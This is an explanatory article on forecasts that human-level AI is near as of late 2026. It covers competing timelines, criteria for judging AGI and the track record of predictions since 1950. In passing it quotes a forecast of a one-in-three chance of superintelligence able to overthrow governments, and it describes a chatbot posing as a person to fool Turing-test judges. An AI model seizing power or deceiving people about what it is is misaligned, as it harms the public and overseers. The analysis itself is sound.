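# Assessing predictions that human-level AI is near

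## What is being predicted, and for when

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the mental work people do, about as well as they do. The industry usually calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term that Mark Gubrud used in 1997 and that the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised around 2002. Several companies now say AGI is their goal. People have forecast its arrival since the 1950s, and at the end of 2026 informed forecasts range from 2027 to mid-century and beyond. Superintelligence is a further stage, in which AI is far better than the best people at virtually every mental task.

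Most current forecasts are based on progress in large language models. Engineers train these programs on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, so that it can work through many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks.

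Forecasters usually summarise their views with a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median gives little information about the spread around it. Someone whose median is 2040 may still think the event has a substantial chance of happening before 2030, and would have good reason to prepare for that possibility.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

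The earliest dates come from people who expect AI to take over AI research before other work. One such forecasting group is the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Its November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. This means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

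The group had changed its forecast quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher sooner than his colleagues did, then gave even odds of it arriving before 2029. The August work dealt largely with an easier milestone, the automated coder, which is AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November change came mainly from an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of how much AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A forecast that moves this far in three months depends heavily on its newest evidence, and could move back if that evidence proved weak.

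In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described a similar change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By mid-November, Patel thought AI that matches the best humans at AI research was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. Patel expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

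Elon Musk wrote in August that AI will match or exceed people in nearly all digital work by the end of 2027, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026). His forecast, made in a reply on the social network X, included coding, research, writing, legal work and design but excluded physical labour. He has previously predicted comparable events by dates that passed without them happening.

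Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo in late November and summarised their positions. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress in which AI rapidly improves AI) will yield systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil still predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

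A larger group of specialists, surveyed before the autumn, gave even later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that the Forecasting Research Institute collected between 20 April and 11 May. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

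The experts' answer, often reported as 2050, is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked what year this would happen, assuming it did. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the later 2050s. This is approximate, since medians of separate answers do not combine exactly, but it shows that the experts were more cautious than the headline year suggests.

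Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, gives no date for AGI, but he published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and still tracks how they turn out. He kept 2048 as the earliest year for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog in his July update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). He predicts that a robot that understands human existence as a six-year-old does will not come before 2050. Both dates are lower bounds, so they don't show how much later he expects such machines.

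### How far the forecasts are about the same thing

Forecasts that look opposed in a headline could all be consistent with the same event. Suppose that in December 2027 a laboratory has a system that outdoes the best human AI researchers, costs far more to run than a human team, and cannot guide a robot through a cluttered kitchen. Lifland and colleagues would have been right about the superhuman AI researcher. The system would not meet the panel's definition of AGI, because it costs too much and because AI research is only one occupation. Brooks's predictions about robots would stand, and Erdil's median date for full automation would still be more than a decade away.

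Survey forecasts vary greatly with the event being predicted, even when the same kind of people are answering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two results from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Different wordings of a single definition can shift the dates by another ten to fifteen years, so survey medians are not precise to the year.

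Definitions explain only part of the gap, however. Erdil and Kokotajlo were asked about the same event, and Erdil gave it about a 20% chance while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. The expert panel and the AI Futures Project also disagree about more than definitions. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039 of AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at most tasks, which requires less ability. The panel's requirements on price and commercial availability and the six months of news between the two forecasts explain some of this difference, but hardly all of it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so the disagreement lies somewhere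 in the reasoning that leads to the date.

### The argument for an early date, step by step

A forecaster first has to set a target by saying what the AI will be able to do, how well, compared with which people and at what cost. Critics object that the target is vague, or so modest that reaching it would not count as human-level AI. Such an objection can change what a forecast means without making the date wrong.

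The next step is to infer general ability from test results. AI systems have recently passed tests that few people expected them to pass so soon. In 2026 an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The objection is that success at a task may indicate broad ability in a person but need not in a machine. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either, and that AI research rewards solving well-defined problems even more than mathematics does. Patel thus partly concedes the objection. If AI is strong mainly where results are easy to check, then tests in mathematics support a forecast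 about AI research much better than one about law or management, which would need some further justification.

The third step extends a trend. One common measure is the time horizon: the length of software task that an AI completes with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites METR's finding that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, argues against this kind of extrapolation using the history of steam power. Steam transformed one industry after another for nearly two hundred years after 1712, but around 1900 it stopped being the best answer to new problems such as powered flight. The same may happen to current machine learning, though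 Brooks says nobody knows when, or how far present methods can go first. His comparison is a good reason to widen the range of predicted dates, but it gives little support for any particular later date.

Many forecasters also expect AI to speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, which would speed up the research again. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree most about this feedback loop. In the strong version, better AI could use a fixed stock of computers and data far more efficiently, and the loop would run through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it stopped. Ten years of progress might then fit into six months. Erdil argues in the conversation with Patel that the evidence is too thin for high confidence, and he gives the strong version perhaps a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

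Anyone who predicts that a capable system will soon change the world must also assume rapid deployment, the spread of a working technology into ordinary use at scale. Brooks objects in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, even though extra copies cost nothing, and that each technology that reshaped the world economy needed over 50 years of continuous use at scale to do so. Some of the people selling AI have begun to make a milder version of this point. Wright (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time* that OpenAI's chief executive now expects AI to take longer to go mainstream than he once thought, because changing people's behaviour "is much harder than the tech nerds realize".

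The last step concludes that machines will replace workers. The objection is that a job is more than a list of tasks, so a system that can do many of the tasks may still be a poor substitute for the employee. Some people who expect human-level AI soon agree, at least about present systems. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. Patel rejects the idea that a system such as GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

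Because each step depends on the ones before it, a reader who gives each of four successive steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about 41%. The dependence is not strict, though, and human-level AI could still arrive early if some steps fail. A steep enough trend could bring it early without any further acceleration, and a strong enough acceleration could make up for weaknesses that today's tests reveal. Deployment and effects on jobs come after the capability, so an objection to either does not count against an early date for human-level AI.

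### Impossible, not soon, or soon with slow effects

People who doubt the early forecasts hold three different positions. The first, held by a few thinkers, is that machines cannot reach human intelligence at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill depends on bodily know-how that formal rules cannot capture, and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that mathematical understanding goes beyond anything a computer can calculate. If they were right, any predicted date would be too early. But an argument about what machines can truly understand bears on forecasts of human-level AI only if it also shows that there is work machines will never do. That is harder to show for mathematics now that AI has helped solve famous problems.

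A much more common view is that human-level AI is possible but not soon. Erdil's median of 2040 and the panel's answers fit this view, as does Brooks's belief that progress may need methods nobody has yet made practical. People who hold this view dispute the inference from tests, the trend or the self-acceleration. Milder versions of the view differ little from predictions that human-level AI is near. Patel notes that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either one warranted a serious plan.

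Other sceptics accept that very capable AI may come soon but expect it to take decades to change offices, hospitals and factories. Brooks holds both this view and the previous one. Williams similarly divides the early-date outlook into three claims: that AI will soon automate its own development, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically very shortly after that. He is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but knows of no decisive argument for their position. He thinks their best arguments show at most that these things will happen more slowly, more unevenly or on a smaller scale.

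## Criteria for deciding that AI has reached human level

Judging whether a forecast of human-level AI has come true requires first deciding what would count as human level. Researchers have proposed criteria since 1950. Today's systems meet some, plainly fail others, and have debatable results on several more, partly because every criterion uses a sample of human abilities as evidence about the rest.

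### Holding a conversation

In 1950, Alan Turing described the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to decide which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 the average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Contest organisers later turned this into a pass mark, which a machine met by fooling 30% of the judges. In his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, Brooks argues that Turing meant the game only as a device for discussing whether machines could think, and that the press made it a benchmark.

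Builders can exploit the Turing test by giving their machine a character that excuses its mistakes. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, who could hardly be expected to know much or to write perfect English. It convinced 33% of the judges at one event in 2014 that it was human, but AI researchers were unimpressed.

Large language models have since passed a stricter version of the Turing test. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. The judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona.

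AI passed the Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, in 2025, but hardly any forecaster treats that as the year human-level AI arrived. A five-minute chat tests very little of what people can do. A longer conversation with a judge who knows the usual weaknesses of language models would be harder to pass, but the machine would still have to hide abilities that no person has, such as instant arithmetic, which is an odd requirement for a system meant to be useful.

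### Doing a job

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. To pass, AI would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. This test comes much closer to what most people want to know about human-level AI. It also covers physical work, which many current forecasts leave out.

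Engineers could pass much of the employment test by building a separate machine for each job, without creating anything like general intelligence. Nilsson saw this problem and urged researchers to build a single system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as a new employee does. Employers can also redesign a job around a machine's limits. At a self-service checkout, the customer does part of the cashier's work, so the machine hasn't taken over the whole job.

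The closest thing to a current score is for tasks, which are easier to test than whole jobs. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation involves, and experienced workers provided over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on them. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. But the projection uses a standard of minimally sufficient quality, and the sample contains only tasks that a language model could attempt. Most jobs require better than barely adequate work with a 30% failure rate.

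Brooks similarly set two jobs as goals. The first is an elder care worker, a robot that looks after an old person at home. According to his *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, its work would include helping the person into bed, understanding a request for "that red one, over there", and noticing that the toilet has stopped flushing and calling someone to repair it. The second is a services logistics planner, which needs no body and designs how a service will run, for example by working out how people will move through a new dialysis ward.

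Brooks also wanted such systems to look after themselves. He recalls a comment about the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and the program AlphaGo, that a cup of coffee kept Lee going while AlphaGo needed 200 engineers. He declined to design a test or competition for either job because he expected researchers to game it, and was content to let customers decide which systems were worth paying for. Commercial success is hard to fake for long, but sales also depend on price, insurance and regulation, so a capable system could fail in the market or reach it years late.

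No robot in 2026 can do the elder care worker's job. AI is much closer to doing the planner's job, since agents can write a simulation of patients moving through a ward and draft a plan from the results. A hospital would still need people to find out what the nurses want, negotiate over the budget and take responsibility if the ward doesn't work.

### Four things children can do

Brooks also proposed four intermediate goals: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He deliberately gave them no formal definition. The judges would be generally informed people who had spent a long time with both the AI system and children of the relevant age. Brooks wanted them to assess competence, meaning broad ability in an area, rather than performance on particular tasks.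 Because there are no test questions, developers can't train a system on them in advance. However, two fair-minded judges may disagree, and the procedure provides no way to resolve their disagreement.

Brooks's first example is that a two-year-old recognises a chair by what it is for. The child will call something a chair even if it has the wrong number of legs or belongs to a doll, and can see that a rock would do as a seat. The image-recognition systems of 2018 mostly matched visual features and were poor at recognising function. Multimodal models, language models that also take in images, can now judge sensibly from a photograph whether someone could sit on a boulder. Brooks's other example is harder for them. A child who has seen one drawing of a giraffe will from then on recognise a photograph, a toy or a living giraffe. A current model can use a single example well during a conversation,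 but its underlying network does not normally change, so what it learned is lost afterwards unless other software stores a note. Present systems have most of the recognition ability that Brooks asked for, but much less of the permanent learning.

Brooks's language goal is to match four-year-olds, most of whom cannot read, and his examples are largely about talking. Models' ability to write and argue at length therefore makes the goal look easier than it is. A four-year-old knows when someone is interrupting, tells from people's eyes whom a remark is meant for, understands a strong accent on first hearing and picks out one voice in a noisy room. The child can also follow nonsense and hypotheticals, and make a two-word interjection that depends on several minutes of earlier conversation. Language models easily handle the context, nonsense and hypotheticals, and speech systems are far better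 than the smart speakers Brooks criticised. A family dinner with several conversations going on at once is harder. A voice assistant without a camera cannot see who is looking at whom, and most language benchmarks use text, so they provide little evidence about how well systems would follow such a conversation. A judge would probably pass a current system on one-to-one conversation but hesitate to pass it on the family dinner.

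AI has clearly not met the criterion of dexterity. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, eat soft food with chopsticks, fold clothes and safely pick up a cat, and Brooks requires a robot to do such tasks in an unfamiliar place with objects it has never encountered. Robots have made coffee in laboratory kitchens while adapting to obstacles, but none has a child's general dexterity.

For social understanding, Brooks describes the false-belief task. A child watches someone see a toy elephant in box A and leave the room. The experimenter then moves the elephant to box B and asks the child where the absent person will look for it. A child who understands that beliefs can be false says box A. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave written tasks of this kind to language models and reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. Tomer Ullman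 of Harvard found in 2023 that small changes, such as making the container transparent, could lead the older GPT-3.5 to the wrong answer. Both results concern models that are now several generations old, and both used written stories, in which the author has already picked out the relevant facts. Brooks's standard is an eight-year-old, who works out what people want by watching them and offers help before anyone asks. Current models explain other people's beliefs very well in text, but judges have seen much less of how they do in a room full of people.

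The failure on dexterity counts against forecasts that machines will soon do all human work, but not against forecasts limited to mental work, as most of the early ones are. Brooks considered the four competences crucial for any general intelligence, including his planner, which has no body. That is harder to believe now that AI can do research-level mathematics while no robot has the dexterity of a six-year-old, although mathematics is unusually self-contained compared with work such as looking after an elderly person.

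### Grading machines against adults

Some researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI, based on how a system compares with people across a wide range of non-physical tasks:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | at least as good as the median skilled adult |
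| Expert | at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | at least as good as the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | better than everyone |

The tasks include learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed the 2023 version of ChatGPT at the emerging level. A separate scale describes how much independence people give the system, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts alone.

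"Levels of AGI" rates systems by their percentile among skilled adults but does not fix a list of tasks, so a company could claim a high level by choosing tasks that suit its model. As of late 2026, the best systems outdo nearly everyone at many kinds of mathematics and programming, but their general level depends on how well they do at other tasks. Mertens and colleagues measured how often AI systems produced work of at least minimally sufficient quality, and that success rate does not translate neatly into a percentile among skilled adults.

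Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to remove this freedom in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure it with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. Their framework is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities tend to go together in people. The framework has ten equally weighted parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing and speed. Sarma and colleagues report scores of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 57% for GPT-5 (2025). Long-term memory was among the weakest areas, which is consistent with the giraffe example.

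A total of this kind can mislead. A system with full marks in nine areas and none for storing memories would score 90%, yet it would retain nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers can also hide a weakness by feeding a model an enormous record of past work in place of memory, or by giving it a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against mistaking such workarounds for the missing ability, though an employer may not care about the difference if the workaround works well enough. The framework itself is also open to some doubt, since abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. Still, unlike the single label AGI, the ten scores show where a system falls short.

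### Shares of tasks and the choice a laboratory would make

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses a stricter definition than most, based on the share of tasks AI can do and what the AI costs. It compares AI with people's performance in 2025, so workers who improve by using AI do not raise the standard. To qualify, AI must meet the standard in every mainly non-physical occupation.

A majority of the panel decides whether AGI has arrived, so nobody has to measure all those occupations. This gives the forecast a definite outcome, but panellists must predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology, and experts could be slow to agree or be swayed by a product launch. Even the forecasters who predict the earliest dates do not think any system met this standard in 2026.

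The AI Futures Project defines both the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher by asking whether a leading AI company would sooner give up its people or its AI, rather than by listing tasks. Both criteria include the unglamorous parts of a job that benchmarks miss, such as noticing that a colleague has misunderstood the plan, because the company would suffer if nobody did them.

No company will make the choice, so outsiders have to infer what it would choose. There is plenty of evidence about how much work AI does. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects figures from November, when Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each human workday. Anthropic also rates its work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and puts over 90%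 of the work at or above the fourth level, "AI collaborates".

With figures this high, a leading company might already prefer losing its programmers to losing its AI, but the figures alone can't establish that. Someone has to decide what the code should do and recognise when it does the wrong thing, and a human engineer who writes 5% of the code may still make most of those decisions. Companies can also raise the percentage by letting AI write longer programs. The figures are even weaker evidence about the superhuman AI researcher, which needs good judgement about which experiments are worth running. When Lifland and colleagues fitted their forecasting model to METR's estimate of recent progress, the median date for AI to match an ordinary researcher's judgement of this kind was September 2026. They inferred this from the speed of progress and did not test AI's judgement directly.

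Asking AI companies' staff is more direct. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies regularly ask researchers how far AI could replace a newly hired junior colleague and how much time it saves them. Anthropic has asked its own staff whether its Claude Opus 4.5 model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. Staff know the work, but they may tire of repeated surveys, and Lifland and colleagues caution that self-reports may be too optimistic. The company also controls who answers and what it publishes. It may want to impress investors, or to avoid the attention that would come from announcing that AI can do its research.

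An AI company could meet either staffing criterion while most other workplaces carried on as before. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point to AI researchers in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* He takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but argues that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Economists who care mainly about effects on the wider economy sometimes use the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, often interpreted as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A company would find that acceleration very hard to fake, but the criterion is of little use as a warning because economists could confirm it from statistics only after the change was under way.

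### How the wording moves the date

The best evidence that definitions matter comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked different respondents about each milestone.

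*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose forecasts were 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation. The researchers also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. The 69-year gap between the two main forecasts is puzzling. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the dates ought to be close, and it is hard to see which occupation could remain beyond machines that are better and cheaper at every task.

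The survey's wording does not support Sarma and colleagues' explanation for the later date, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption for both milestones, so an occupation would count as automatable even if no employer bought the machines. Even in a careful review, Sarma and colleagues at one point confuse the survey's "every task" definition with a much easier one from an earlier poll, which required machines only to do most professions as well as a typical person. Newspaper readers are even more likely to confuse the definitions.

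Sandkühler and colleagues could not explain the gap and suggest that their framing of the question may have caused it. One plausible cause is that, before the automation question, researchers considered particular occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and then had to name one they expected to be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about a hard case will probably give a later date than people who have only read the abstract phrase "every task". The form of the answer also matters. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which a milestone becomes 50% likely and others for its probability by a given year, and the people who give probabilities tend to imply later dates.

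Researchers already expected full automation to come much later than high-level machine intelligence in 2016. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence that year was 2061, while the median answer for full automation, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was 100 years away. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts called the two milestones "conceptually similar" and the automation estimates strikingly later. The 2022 survey put them at 2060 and 2164. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the forecasts were 13 and 48 years earlier. The change shows that researchers had become more optimistic about the pace of progress, but forecasts that can shift by 48 years in a single year, and that depend this much on phrasing, are a poor guide to when AI will reach human level.

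AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. As the title indicates, expected dates had moved earlier. But the survey came before most of the progress that led forecasters to bring their dates forward in late 2026, so it cannot show whether AI researchers in general have done the same.

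### Moved goalposts and targets that nobody can miss

People who expect human-level AI soon often complain that sceptics keep changing their criteria. They say that when a machine does something a sceptic said machines could not do, the sceptic decides that it never required intelligence. The imitation game fits this description. It was the most famous test of machine intelligence for decades, but when a machine passed it convincingly, few people thought the result important.

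Abandoning a test can be reasonable, however. Eugene Goostman's success in 2014 had shown that a weak program could fool judges, and Brooks was calling the game a poor test in 2018, years before language models beat it. A fairer question is whether a sceptic wrote down a replacement before machines could meet it. Brooks published the same four childhood competences, with the same ages, in 2008 and 2018. The psychologist Gary Marcus has likewise committed himself to a list of ten tasks. The complaint is fair when a sceptic has never named an achievement that would change their mind.

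Brooks criticizes what he calls "imagining magic" in a 2017 essay on common mistakes in predicting AI. He imagines showing a smartphone to Isaac Newton, who could watch it play films and do calculations but would have no way to work out its limits. Newton might think it could turn lead into gold, and he would not guess that it needed charging. Brooks thinks people are in the same position when they discuss a technology far beyond their own. If someone doubts that a superintelligence could do something, an advocate of the idea can always reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way, and no evidence can refute that.

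This objection is strong against claims about what superintelligence would do, but weak against several of the forecasts made in late 2026. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If AI companies are still competing to hire human researchers in 2028 because their AI cannot manage without them, that forecast will have failed. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can vote on whether a forecast has come true. Elon Musk's forecast that AI will match people at nearly all digital work by the end of 2027 is less definite, because people could argue for years about what counts as "nearly all".

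Brooks's childhood competences have some of the same weakness. He sets no pass mark and doesn't say how long the extended interaction should last, so a sceptic can always ask for more time with the robot. This openness makes the criterion difficult to settle, but also difficult to game. The criterion is still useful in clear cases such as dexterity, where any reasonable judge would reach the same verdict today. People will disagree most when a system is close to passing, which is when they most need an answer.

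Vagueness is the more basic of the two complaints, because people can move the goalposts only if nobody fixed the criteria in advance. Sarma and colleagues point out that prediction platforms have to replace "reaching AGI" with conditions that someone can verify, which makes the target narrower and usually easier, and so probably makes the predicted date earlier. On the prediction platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under conditions less demanding than many definitions of AGI. When AI meets those conditions, forecasters will know who answered the platform's question correctly, but they may still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived.

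## Predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2017

Many early forecasters of human-level AI gave dates that have now passed, so their predictions can be checked. The best-known predictions mostly failed, and people who doubt today's forecasts often cite them. But they poorly represent what AI researchers expected at the time, and their failure is weaker evidence about new predictions than it first appears.

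### The best-known predictions

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | A machine will fool 30% of judges in a five-minute typed conversation | about 2000 | Convincingly achieved in 2025 |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957–58 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967–68 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957–58 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967–68 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s, in 1996 |
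| Simon, 1960 (reprinted 1965) | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980–85 | Not yet |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work will probably exist | 2000 | Not yet |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved | within a generation | Not by the 1990s |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer will match the brain's computing power | 2010 | His figure was reached in time, without human-level AI |
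| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer will pass the Turing test | 2029 | A five-minute version was passed in 2025 |

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits would be enough for the imitation game. Computers had that much storage well before 2000, but no program of the time came close to passing, and the model that passed in 2025 needed far more storage.

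Simon, an economist and psychologist, and Newell, a computer scientist, were right about what computers could do with chess and theorems, but they were about 30 years too early on both. Many of the first AI researchers made a larger mistake in believing that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, since Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess.

Simon's prediction about "any work" is probably the most quoted. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many of these quotations to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. However, he was writing about comparative advantage, the principle that people do best to specialise where they lag least, even if someone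 else is better at everything. People could therefore keep those jobs even if machines were able to do them. The context qualifies Simon's forecast about employment much more than his forecast about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong.

Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, revised his dates several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of around $500 million. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 guess. Good stated his uncertainty more openly than most forecasters, but his ranges were still too narrow.

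Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In *Life* magazine in 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years and would reach genius level a few months later.

Minsky denied saying this, and there are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in Darrach's article, said that the article contained invented quotations and described demonstrations Darrach never saw. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled thinking that AI would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981, so his view in 1970 is uncertain. The 1967 prediction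 is enough to show that he was too optimistic.

Moravec, a roboticist, based his forecasts on hardware. He estimated that ten trillion calculations a second would match the human brain, and extended the trend in computing power until machines reached that speed. Computers reached it on schedule or earlier, but nobody knew how to make them intelligent. He also predicted that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, a deadline that falls in 2038.

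Kurzweil, an inventor, relied on similar trends, and he has the best-documented record of these forecasters. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two extra years for each to come true. Of the 531 verdicts, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were unclassifiable. Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive because many of the statements were specific. Kurzweil credited himself with 102 correct predictions out of 108, and later 127 out of 147, which suggests that he learned little from his mistakes. His date for the Turing test could still hold under stricter rules, such as the two-hour interviews he agreed to in a 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur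 Mitchell Kapor.

### The funding collapses

Disappointed funders cut much of their support for AI research. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that machines could not translate general scientific text and would not be able to soon, and the US government then cancelled its support for machine translation. Around 1973 the Pentagon's research agency cut its spending on AI. In Britain a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. People now call such periods "AI winters", although historians disagree about how severe this one was. Nils Nilsson, who proposed the employment test, described 1975 to 1985 as boom years because the promise of applications kept total funding up.

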